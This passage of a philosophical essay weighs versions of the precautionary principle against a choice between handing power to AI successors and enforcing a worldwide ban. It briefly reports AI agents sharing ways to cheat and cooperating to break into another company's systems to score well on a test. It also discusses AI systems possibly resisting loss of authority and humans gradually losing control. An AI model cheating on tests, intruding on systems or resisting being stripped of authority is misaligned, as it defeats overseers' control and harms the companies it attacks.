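Some philosophers think that precaution has a deeper problem than paralysis. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argues that no version of the principle is a reasonable rule for decisions that may lead to what he calls fatal outcomes, meaning outcomes bad enough to call for precaution. He assumes that people can rank outcomes by how likely and how bad they are, but not that they can put numbers on either. The more powerful of his two theorems shows that four conditions can't all be true:

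- **Precaution:** If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the less dangerous act is preferable. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally undesirable, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Archimedes:** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a strictly better nonfatal one, some non-negligible reduction in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
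- **Dominance:** If an act's outcome is at least as good as another act's in every possible state of the world, the other act isn't preferable to it.
- **Total order:** Preferences between acts are complete (they cover every pair of acts), asymmetric (nobody prefers A to B and also B to A) and transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C).

Stewart points out that Peterson must mean a ranking that allows ties, since his argument relies on people being indifferent between some acts.

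The conflict is mainly between precaution and the Archimedes condition, which allows people to accept a greater chance of disaster in exchange for better ordinary prospects. Although each trade is fair, enough of them together raise the chance of disaster by more than precaution allows.

These conditions cannot all be kept, and in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), Peterson rejects precaution because he considers the others fundamental to rational choice. His example is a drug trial in London in 2006 that left six healthy volunteers critically ill. He thinks the researchers should have been more careful, for instance by not dosing all six at almost the same time. But a rule against acting without enough knowledge of the dangers would have stopped most drug trials, including the useful ones.

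He still accepts precaution as a guide to belief. He thinks people assessing a risk should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, because wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous, while wrongly believing it is hazardous seldom is. This advice is sensible for new drugs but harder to follow for AI, where a false alarm might lead governments to set up a worldwide enforcement agency, and that mistake could be disastrous too.

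### Boyer-Kassem's objections

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied to Peterson in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). He accepts the logic of the theorem but rejects its premises.

Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's conditions require a list of everything that might happen, and people often invoke precaution because they have no such list. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for example, came as a surprise. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stands by his theorem. According to Boyer-Kassem, Peterson replies that he assumes nothing about what the person choosing knows. He assumes only that there is some ranking of likelihoods and outcomes, which that person might discover with more information. Boyer-Kassem grants this, except where outcomes can't be compared even in principle.

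His next objection is that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely way for each act to end in disaster. He imagines a leak at a nuclear power plant and two ways to repair it. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first repair would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance. The second would kill them in six different situations, each with a 4% chance. The condition favors the second repair because 4% is less than 10%, even though that repair's total chance of killing the team is 24%. If someone describes the six situations as one, the condition favors the first repair instead.

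Peterson thinks the merged description is better, and notes that respectable decision theories also give different answers under different descriptions. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem answers that Peterson hasn't explained why it is better. He adds that the six situations could involve six different accidents, or disasters that aren't all equally bad, and then it isn't obvious which to merge.

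Leximin has the same difficulty in the invented example. Without the pause, it ranks accepting successors above delay. But if we split the case of bad successors and accountable humans into two, one where the successors feel nothing and one where they have pointless aims, accepting successors has three outcomes of −50 while delay still has two. Leximin then ranks delay higher, even though the split only adds a column and changes nothing about the world. Maximin and minimax regret would give the same answers as before.

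Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to Archimedes. Believers in precaution think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit could make up for risking them. Archimedes rules this out, so the two conflict. Peterson concedes that the intuition behind Archimedes "is at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that a believer in precaution is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to", and that the theorem merely shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

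I think most readers would agree that he is right, since nobody is irrational merely for rejecting a premise she never held. Stewart's later work supports the same reading, although he wrote it to defend Peterson. He proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require every pair of options to be comparable, and replaces Archimedes with a much weaker condition. The new condition requires at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, where the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Precaution rules out any such pair. Stewart's result shows that incomparable values can't rescue precaution from the theorem, but it also makes clear that the disagreement is over whether any extra risk of catastrophe is worth taking.

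### Stefánsson on trading risks for benefits

Most defenders of precaution accept some extra risk. Stefánsson uses AI as his example in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018). Many people who have heard that AI might cause a catastrophe still support research on it because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and pollution and improve medical diagnoses. Stefánsson asks what follows if a precautionary rule allows such trade-offs.

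He replaces Archimedes with a condition called Weak Archimedes. Under this condition, making a nonfatal outcome more likely relative to a strictly worse nonfatal one can at least counterbalance some non-negligible increase in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome. The benefit no longer has to balance the risk exactly. This answers the philosopher Daniel Steel's objection that people who can only sort evidence into "some" and "strong", or outcomes into "good" and "excellent", cannot identify an exact balance.

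Stefánsson proves that Weak Archimedes, Peterson's precaution condition and transitivity can't all hold if the likelihood of a catastrophe can be raised by enough to trigger the precaution condition. To illustrate with percentages, which the proof doesn't need, suppose an increase of five percentage points triggers the condition but an increase of one doesn't. A government considers five successive changes to a policy, each adding one point of risk and a benefit large enough to justify it. Each version is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last is at least as good as the original. But the last is five points riskier, so the precaution condition ranks the original above it.

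The government could instead use a fixed limit. If two acts could lead to equally undesirable fatal outcomes, and only one does so with a likelihood above the limit, the other is preferable under this version of precaution. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but it conflicts with Weak Archimedes when a risk is already exactly at the limit, because no benefit could then justify increasing it. Stefánsson weakens the condition further to exclude that case, and finds a different problem.

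He calls the next condition Sub-alternative Dominance. Suppose two plans can be divided into matching parts, and every part of the chosen plan will happen. If each part of one plan is at least as good as the matching part of the other, the whole plan should be at least as good too. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year. The condition applies only if the parts don't affect one another's likelihood or value. It doesn't cover having a drink every night for a year, because the combined effect is worse than the sum of the effects of each evening's drink.

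A rule with a fixed limit breaks this condition even when the parts don't interact. If the limit is 1%, a regulator could approve ten chemicals that each carry an independent 0.3% risk of the same catastrophe, for a total risk of about 3%. To stay under the limit, she would have to consider every chemical anyone might ever submit, all at once. Stefánsson admits that this isn't a contradiction in the way circular preferences are, but thinks it makes the rule impossible to use.

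Defenders of precaution can escape both results by refusing all trades between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to take seriously. In *Comment* (2019), Boyer-Kassem challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results, using the theory of how groups combine opinions on connected questions. Stefánsson himself says the results don't apply when people can't make even rough comparisons of likelihood, though he doubts that anyone is often so ignorant.

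### Which results apply to AI succession

These theorems apply to someone who finds the strong precautionary principle paralysing and tries to soften it by ignoring small risks and accepting some trade-offs. They don't refute the strong principle itself, which lets no benefit make up for a catastrophic risk, so its defenders will reject both Archimedes and Weak Archimedes. They don't refute maximin either, because it ignores likelihoods and so doesn't satisfy Peterson's precaution condition.

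Stefánsson's result about transitivity is the most relevant to her, because it fits Ball's worry about gradual delegation. If each step brings a real benefit and only a slight extra risk, a softened rule could permit every step and still forbid the overall result. To avoid this, people could compare each new step with the starting point as well as with the previous step. But then they must at some stage refuse a change that looks no worse than those they have already accepted.

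The problem with fixed limits is less serious for AI systems than for chemicals. A regulator who licensed AI systems one at a time could let the total risk grow too large. But AI systems can interact, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared ways to cheat, and Sub-alternative Dominance doesn't apply to parts that interact. A regulator has good reason to assess such systems together whatever rule she follows.

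Peterson's precaution condition gives little guidance on the central choice between accepting successors and delaying them, because it compares acts only if their fatal outcomes are equally undesirable. If bad successors would kill everyone and a failed delay would lead to tyranny, the condition applies only if extinction and tyranny are equally bad.

People could avoid ranking extinction against tyranny by counting every catastrophe the same and choosing the option less likely to cause one. Peterson's other theorem is an objection to rules like this, under which two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. Suppose two options each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. The first has an 8% risk of extinction and a 2% risk of tyranny, and the second has the reverse. The rule treats them as equally good, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse should prefer the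 second, which has a lower risk of extinction and the same total risk.

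## Can a narrower precautionary principle give an answer?

Defenders of precaution don't have to rank extinction against tyranny if they can narrow the principle until only one of those dangers triggers it. The principle would then forbid the options that carry that danger and permit the rest. They could narrow it by requiring more evidence or by counting fewer harms as catastrophes, but either change has to apply to every option.

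### A minimum level of evidence

The simplest repair is a de minimis condition, a fixed level of evidence that a danger must reach before the principle applies. People already apply a similar condition in everyday life. For example, an airline wouldn't cancel a flight because a passenger dreamt that it would crash.

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this repair is inadequate because the principle still recommends both for and against a precaution whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harms meets the same minimum. Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum is a 1% chance of catastrophe, that a handover carries a 20% chance and that a worldwide ban on handover carries a 2% chance. The principle forbids both, even though the handover is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. A minimum of 5% would permit the ban, but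 the choice of 5% would need its own justification.

Steel also rejects several other replies to the objection, including one from Sandin, who defended precaution against Harris and Holm. Sandin suggested that each use of the principle has a context in which only one danger matters. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate subject. Steel answers that nobody has a good reason to leave plausible and serious harms out of a decision. A summit on AI takeover would make this mistake if it left tyranny for another summit to discuss.

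Other defenders rely on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that regulating is itself an action, so a government does harm if enforcing a regulation leads to disaster. Its reason for enforcing the regulation was a duty to protect people, which this view treats as weaker than the duty not to harm them. Applied to AI, the distinction might give a company a duty not to build successors, but it gives governments no special justification for stopping others from building them.

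The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe with little sacrifice, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. Steel objects that the choice in such cases is obvious even without the rule. Gardiner's rule also doesn't apply to AI succession, because none of the main options is sure to prevent catastrophe.

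In *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, the philosopher Marko Ahteensuu (2007) would apply the principle to precautions as well, treating the risks on both sides symmetrically. Under his suggested wording, a precaution must not plausibly impose an unacceptable risk of its own. He adds that precautions include tests and requests for more information as well as bans. Governments could therefore demand safety tests for AI systems even if they could not enforce a worldwide ban. But tests don't stop anyone from handing over power, so the original danger would remain. Ahteensuu mentions that contradictions might arise only where people must trade one unacceptable risk against another, and he sets that possibility aside, but AI succession seems to be such a case.

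### Steel's proposal

Steel builds his version of the principle to answer a dilemma raised by critics, who call the weak principle trivial and the strong one incoherent. He thinks proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk, can resolve the dilemma, but that earlier writers left the idea too vague. A precaution milder than a ban might still do enough harm to trigger the principle, so it isn't enough to say that milder precautions are possible.

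The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his full proposal. The proposal begins with a meta-principle, a rule about which decision rules people may use. Under this principle, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. A government breaks the principle if its decision procedure cannot give an answer until scientists agree, or if it keeps postponing action while it waits for better data.

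The meta-principle isn't enough to decide what to do about a particular threat. People must also specify a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Steel calls these three the tripod, and they closely resemble Manson's three parts. Each way of specifying them gives a different version of the precautionary principle.

Proportionality then limits how people may fill them in. Under the consistency requirement, the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency requirement, people should choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. The costs of a measure such as a worldwide ban would include its bad effects on people's lives as well as the money spent.

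Steel also gives a procedure for choosing a version of the principle. People first select a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least stringent knowledge condition that lets them apply the principle consistently, which means the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't rule out its own remedy.

Suppose, for example, that a precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes that could happen through a scientifically plausible mechanism. High emissions meet that standard. A modest carbon tax would cost money, but it has no comparably plausible route to catastrophe, so the principle can recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

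### Testing a worldwide ban on handover

Suppose governments forbid handover and send inspectors to every country to enforce the rule. The safety target is to avoid extinction, permanent tyranny and a future of little value.

One version of the principle sets a low standard of evidence, requiring only a plausible mechanism for the harm. A handover meets this standard, because AI systems might have aims that conflict with human interests, and nobody might be able to dismiss them afterwards. The principle therefore recommends the ban. But inspectors would need access to ministries, armies and large companies to find out whether software is really making the decisions, and a group that captured the inspectorate could use that access to rule. This mechanism is also plausible, so the same version of the principle recommends against the ban, and the ban fails the consistency test.

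Steel's procedure now calls for a higher standard. One candidate is to require that recent events show the first steps towards the catastrophe. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to break into another company's systems. Nuclear inspectors have monitored reactors for decades and have not taken over any government. By this standard, the danger from handover counts but the danger from a narrow inspectorate probably doesn't, so the principle recommends the ban.

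Another candidate is a principle that counts only dangers with a historical precedent. Many rulers have used police powers to keep themselves in office, but no AI system has ever governed a country. The principle would therefore count the danger from enforcement but not the danger from handover, and governments following it would not enforce the ban.

| Evidence required | Danger from handover | Danger from enforcing the ban | Result |
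|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism | Counts | Counts | The ban fails the consistency test |
| Recent events that show the first steps | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Ban handover |
| Past rulers of the same kind who abused their power | Doesn't count | Counts | Don't enforce the ban |
| Proof that catastrophe would follow | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | No precaution |

The last standard violates the meta-principle, since uncertainty would then be a reason to do nothing. The middle two are more demanding than requiring a plausible mechanism, but they require different kinds of evidence, so neither is simply more demanding than the other. We therefore can't decide between them by choosing the least stringent standard that works.

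Both are also open to challenge. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test and had not been offered power over a country. The historical standard is unfair to warnings about any new technology, because a new technology can't have a record of past disasters. No tyranny so far has been permanent either, so if the standard required a precedent for permanence, neither danger would meet it.

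If the ban still lets companies build powerful AI, the humans who control that AI might also become tyrants, even if the inspectors behaved perfectly. Some governments can already use AI to read their citizens' messages. If that counts as a first step towards permanent tyranny, the ban fails the consistency test even under the standard that seemed to favour it.

If the ban did pass, the efficiency requirement would still matter. A law that ended every grant of authority to an AI system after a year, unless a legislature renewed it, might prevent a permanent handover with far less intrusion than worldwide inspections. Governments should then prefer the law, provided it also worked in countries whose legislatures are not independent.

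### Does a higher standard merely choose the winner?

Raising the standard of evidence until one danger no longer meets it can be fair, even if it looks like cheating. A court that requires strong proof from both parties favours neither, and the party with better evidence deserves to win. Steel's procedure also doesn't determine in advance which danger will meet the standard.

We can check whether someone is using a standard in a principled way by imagining that the evidence reversed. Suppose she adopts the recent-events standard because it supports a ban on handover. A few years later, AI systems have behaved well in every test, and the inspectors have begun to arrest journalists. She is using the standard in a principled way if she accepts that it now counts against the ban. If she instead looks for a new standard that still supports the ban, she had decided on the ban before choosing a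 standard.

Even someone who applies the standard sincerely must ignore a danger that falls just below it. If the evidence against handover is slightly stronger than the evidence against enforcement, a standard set between them would rule out handover and ignore the danger of enforcement entirely. This resembles the problem with the extra patient in Stefánsson's epidemic, except that the sharp cutoff is in the evidence instead of the harm.

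In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2015) admires Steel's book but thinks the consistency requirement does less than Steel claims. It tests whether a version of the principle can justify a particular precaution, not whether anyone should accept that version. Steel says the requirement eliminates versions that ban everything. Munthe replies that such a version would merely have no practical use, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. His own requirement is that a plausible principle must not systematically ban every option.

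Munthe also objects that people could set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable ways and get proportionate but radically different recommendations. He says proportionality therefore gives "scant guidance" on which version of the principle to prefer. Choosing one would require an ethical theory of how much to sacrifice for safety, which he thinks Steel avoids giving.

Two narrower versions of the precautionary principle can each be consistent but impossible to follow together if they have different safety targets. For AI succession, a version that aims to avoid human extinction might forbid handover and permit the ban, since it is much harder to describe how inspections would lead to extinction. A version that aims to avoid permanent rule by a human tyrant might forbid the ban and permit handover, since AI successors would leave no human in a position to be that tyrant.

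The philosopher Sune Hannibal Holm (not the Søren Holm of the life-extension dispute) makes a milder criticism of Steel's account of consistency in *Deciding in the Dark* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*, 2019). His paper is about synthetic biology, in which scientists redesign living things. Two critics, Bedau and Triant, had argued that regulators in this field would know too little about the consequences to use a precautionary principle, and should rely on virtues instead. Holm thinks their real complaint is about incoherence, and that Steel's tripod is a strong response to it. But he worries that incoherence may still arise within Steel's account. The conflict between the two safety targets is one way it could.

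Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a harm of the precaution. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) discusses a proposal by Kramer and colleagues to count lost opportunities as harms, and finds that it has a "potentially devastating implication" for the principle. Under this proposal, a potentially permanent ban on AI could fail the consistency test even if its inspectors never abused anyone.

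Steel might answer that history supports leaning towards precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people should look for a way to correct any systematic pattern of serious errors, and that delay in responding to environmental threats is one. He also examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. Where they had regulated, the rules were usually limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. He thinks delay is common because the people who gain from a risky activity are often influential, while its victims may be far away or not yet born.

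This explanation fits the AI industry rather well, and is a reason to distrust companies that keep asking for more proof of danger. But a worldwide ban isn't much like a warning label. Boyer-Kassem, in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019), notes that Steel's historical evidence concerns health and environmental policy, although Steel applies the principle more widely, even to preemptive war. Nobody has tried worldwide enforcement of this kind, so the history of regulation can't show how often it goes wrong. Boyer-Kassem thinks Steel escapes the original dilemma, but adds that applying Steel's proposal would still require further discussion and value judgements.

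### Taleb's ruin condition

Some defenders narrow the principle by severity instead of evidence. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors restrict it to ruin, a loss from which a whole system can never recover. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) would forbid an action suspected of risking ruin unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. It leaves smaller dangers to ordinary comparisons of cost and benefit.

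Taleb and colleagues argue partly from repetition. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If the risk is one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000. A society that accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could make up for any chance of it.

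Taleb and colleagues call the charge of paralysis a fallacy. Critics say that nothing is completely safe, and that a cautious person could never cross the road. They answer that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. Taleb and colleagues therefore treat nuclear power, in small amounts, as a local danger that governments can manage in the ordinary way. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably and damage the whole food system.

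This is a good reply to Sunstein's arsenic example and to most of the everyday cases that make precaution look absurd, since none of them could ruin humanity.

A narrower principle doesn't help when both options risk ruin. Handover to AI successors could lead to extinction, and enforcement could lead to a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Both would be ruin, since Taleb and colleagues define ruin by whether a system can recover, and give extinction only as an example. If any chance of ruin is infinitely bad, then handover and enforcement are both infinitely bad, and the principle gives no way to choose between them, which is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The problem remains even if only extinction counts as ruin, because members of the draft treaty might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and a principle that requires near-certainty of safety would hardly permit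 the risk of nuclear war.

The point about repetition doesn't settle the matter either. Permanent human control exposes people to a risk of tyranny every year. If that risk stayed at one in ten thousand a year, tyranny would more likely than not arrive within 7,000 years, whereas people would hand over power only once. But successors would also face new dangers every year, and might fight each other or lose control of their own machines. The annual risk of human tyranny might also fall as institutions improved. The formula counts against any arrangement with a constant risk that nobody can reduce, whoever is in charge.

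Taleb and colleagues warn that positive action against a real threat of ruin may introduce new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the activity that causes the threat, or to add barriers that stop damage from spreading. If every AI company stopped voluntarily, that would remove a danger without adding a powerful new institution. But companies compete, and a worldwide inspectorate to make them stop is the sort of added structure that Taleb and colleagues distrust.

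Supporters of genetically modified crops argue that hunger is a risk too. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They think better economic and agricultural policies could reduce hunger without the crops. If so, refusing the crops is safe. Anyone using the same reply against AI successors would have to show that people can refuse them without accepting another risk of ruin.

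### Judging one decision or all of them

Even if only one side threatened catastrophe, the principle might give different answers depending on how people divide up their decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this argument in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.

Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and aggregative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden catastrophe caused by people or machines with centralised control over the means, as in a nuclear war. An aggregative risk builds up as many connected systems gradually weaken, until some shock brings them down. Vredenburgh's example is a financial crisis in which banks that depend on each other let their cash reserves shrink over the years. No single bank causes the crisis, and nothing goes visibly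 wrong until the reserves are too low. AI could weaken politics, the economy and the armed forces in a similar way if people used it everywhere without suitable safeguards.

The precautionary principle has trouble with this second kind of risk. A hospital that adopts one more AI system adds almost nothing to the danger and may help many patients. If officials judge that decision alone, the risk is too small to trigger the principle, but if they judge all such decisions together, the risk may be large enough to justify a ban. Looking for the point at which the total becomes too high doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold is probably vague and one more system never seems to make the difference.

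Vredenburgh adds that decisive risks can accumulate in the same way, since each slightly more advanced system may add a little to the chance of extinction. The principle includes no rule for how many decisions to judge together, and no one answer holds under every way of grouping them. She expects culture and politics to determine which grouping officials use, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic about whether they will consider the long term.

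Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a frightening accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks, but notes that a gradually weakening system may have no serious accidents until it is too late. She recommends testing whole systems for resilience, as central banks have tested banks since the last financial crisis. She also thinks it would be wrong for a regulator to leave safety rules weak in the hope that a disaster will prompt action, because that would treat the victims merely as a means.

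Her argument also applies to enforcement, although she doesn't discuss this. A treaty's inspectors might ask for access to slightly smaller computers, then to researchers' job histories, then to their messages. Each request could look reasonable and have almost no chance of leading to tyranny by itself. If people judge AI development as a whole but judge enforcement one request at a time, the ban will look much safer than it is. If they judge enforcement as a whole but AI development one step at a time, AI will look too safe. They have to group the risks the same way on both sides, and then both dangers may again be large enough to trigger the principle.

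### Evidence that could separate the dangers

People would be justified in treating handover and enforcement differently if they had much better evidence for one route to catastrophe than for the other, judged by the same standard and over the same period. They could get some of that evidence.

The most useful evidence about handover would show how AI systems behave when they have real authority and no longer benefit from pretending to be well behaved. Researchers could give systems control of small organisations for long periods, keep the ability to take it back, and see whether the systems resist losing it. If systems from several developers kept trying to hold on to power after training designed to prevent it, the case for a ban would be much stronger. Good behaviour would count for less unless researchers could explain how training had produced the system's aims and predict what it would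 do in new situations.

To assess the risks of enforcement, researchers could study whether inspectorates with a narrow purpose tend to acquire wider powers, and how often governments let emergency powers expire on time. A few countries could try monitoring AI chips and publish how much access the inspectors needed. If inspectors could do the job for years without watching ordinary people, and a court could still overrule them, enforcement would look unlikely to lead to permanent tyranny. That outcome would look much more likely if cheaper training methods kept forcing inspectors to check smaller computers.

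Under a ban that leaves powerful AI in human hands, developers would have to provide separate evidence that a president or chief executive couldn't turn the systems against everyone else, even after replacing the staff who were supposed to prevent it. Laboratory tests in which a system refuses illegal orders would be only a start, because a tyrant could retrain the system.

Evidence about what people could reverse would also matter. Sunstein's irreversibility principle gives extra weight to keeping options open, and a drift towards tyranny that people could notice and stop would be less dangerous than a handover they could never undo. But people would have to show that they could stop such a drift, for example by closing a trial inspectorate against the wishes of those who ran it.

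## Is continued human control the default?

One way to save the strong precautionary principle from paralysis is to exempt one option, so that the principle no longer forbids all of them. If human control is the default, anyone who wants to replace it must show that the replacement carries no plausible risk of catastrophe, and humans stay in charge if nobody can show this. Criminal courts work in a similar way. Jurors who can't tell whether a defendant is guilty must acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case.

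Making continued human control the default would end the paralysis, but so would any other default. A rule that exempted AI successors and demanded proof of safety from anyone who wanted to keep humans in charge would be just as decisive. Courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Human control needs a similar justification, because the need for a default doesn't favor one default over another.

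The scope of the exemption is also unclear. Humans would keep the deciding authority under an enforced delay, a limited pause or permanent human control of powerful AI, so we would still have to choose between these. Nobody has ever lived under permanent human control of powerful AI. People might trust the present arrangement because they have long experience of governments that depend on soldiers and taxpayers. A president with an army of obedient machines would be as new as an AI government, so this experience is no reason to exempt him.

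### What "doing nothing" could mean

The default is often whatever happens if nobody acts, which may not keep things as they are. Someone in a boat drifting downstream, for example, has to row to stay where she is. A person who wants to leave things as they are might want humans to go on deciding the long-term future, or might want governments not to interfere with the companies building AI. If the companies' work leads to AI succession, these are opposite policies.

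In his argument about the silent consensus, Dean Ball explains how humans could lose control without a rebellion or a decision to hand over power. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories. They do this better than human managers at rival firms, even when those managers use AI. Human involvement only slows the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve what machines demand more than what people want, and political power may shift along with economic power. Solving the alignment problem wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since the AI systems might be doing exactly what their owners asked.

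The computer scientist David Duvenaud shares Ball's worry. In an article summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he warns that while AI labs race to prevent rogue takeovers, a subtler danger is developing, in which AI outcompetes people in every part of society.

An owner who stops managing a company still owns it. Shareholders already leave most decisions to executives and can dismiss them if they don't like the results. For Ball's story to end in succession, owners must also become unable to take back control. Competition could cause this, because an owner who reinstated human managers would lose business to firms that had not. She might keep the legal right to intervene but be unable to afford to use it. A government could solve the problem by requiring every firm to keep humans in charge, but that would itself be an action. If firms in other countries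 were free to automate, the government might also need those countries to agree.

Some people reply that humans don't control the world now, because nobody does. Ball accepts that there is no "we" who decides what happens, but points out that no other species seriously competes with humans for resources. Humans collectively come first in world affairs, and they could lose that position even though no individual holds it.

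Ball is forecasting how strong these pressures will be, and he doesn't prove that they will end human control. If he is roughly right, the effect of a precautionary rule depends on which meaning of "doing nothing" it exempts. Exempting inaction would let humans drift into succession and might forbid the laws that could prevent it. Exempting the present distribution of power would permit those laws, including some that need worldwide enforcement and so risk tyranny. People who call human control the default usually mean the present distribution of power, so they can't also claim to be merely leaving things alone.

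### Loss aversion and trust in nature

A strong precautionary principle may forbid everything, yet many people find it helpful. Sunstein thinks it guides them only because they notice some of the risks in a situation and overlook the others. He attributes this to several habits of thought, two of which may also explain why human control seems to need no defence.

The first habit is loss aversion. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining something equally good, and they measure losses and gains from where they are now. Sunstein gives the example of people who want to ban all human cloning, who see the possible harms clearly but tend to forget the patients who might die without treatments that cloning could provide. Likewise, the end of human rule looks like a loss, while the cures that a better government would have produced look only like missed gains. People also tolerate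 familiar dangers more readily than new ones. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year without causing much alarm. Human tyranny is an old danger and AI takeover a new one, so people may fear takeover more even if the two are equally likely.

Sunstein also thinks people trust nature too much. According to one estimate he cites, radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human sources. Yet people worry much more about nuclear power than about sunlight. Some people see human rule as part of a natural or divine order too. NDTV Profit reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. That is a reason for people who share his faith, but others will want to know why the existing order is good.

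Explaining why people find a belief attractive doesn't refute it. Sunstein himself accepts that it makes sense to be more careful with new risks when nobody can assign probabilities to them. Some extra caution about AI is reasonable because historians have studied thousands of years of human government, including its worst failures, while nobody has studied an AI government. In a later essay, *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) agrees that it often makes sense to protect nature, but denies that we can use the precautionary principle to decide when or how much. Human rule may well deserve protection too, but we need some way other than the precautionary principle to determine whether it does.

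### The reversal test

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose to pay more for the reliable service.

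Bostrom and Ord call it status quo bias when someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it preserves the present state of affairs. Their reversal test is meant to detect this. It has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average human intelligence, that people reject because they expect bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same people about changing the quantity in the opposite direction.
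3. If they think that this would be bad too, ask them to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test is that a quantity can take many values, and only a few are likely to be better than all the values near them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current value happened to be one of those few. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make everyone slightly cleverer, and also bad to make everyone slightly less clever, therefore needs to explain why the current level is better than either.

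We can apply the test to the share of important decisions that humans make or can overrule. Suppose someone opposes giving AI systems a little more authority. We then ask whether humans should take some back, for instance by having a person approve every trade that software now makes on the stock market. If she says that this would also make things worse, she has to explain why today's division of authority is about right. It would be surprising if it were, since companies arrived at it while competing with each other and nobody designed it.

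Many opponents of succession would give a different answer. They think companies have already automated too much and want people to check more of what AI systems do, so they pass the test. Bostrom and Ord say much the same of Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. Sandel seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he isn't simply defending the present level.

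The test has less force against people who oppose a complete handover. Humans still have nearly all the final authority over the long-term future. If more human authority is always better, the best level is the maximum, and it is no coincidence that we are near it. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the test is less definite about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a good stopping point than a narrow one. And authority over AI may not change smoothly, because people can take back most of what they delegate only up to some point. A person could support every small delegation before that point and oppose the one that crosses it, without bias towards the present.

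The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying. He thinks that it applies in fewer circumstances than they suppose, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof it imposes.

### The double reversal test

Some people have good reasons to keep the present level even when it isn't ideal, perhaps because change is expensive or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to account for these reasons. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Nearly everyone would want the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should put more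 poison in the water to prevent this.

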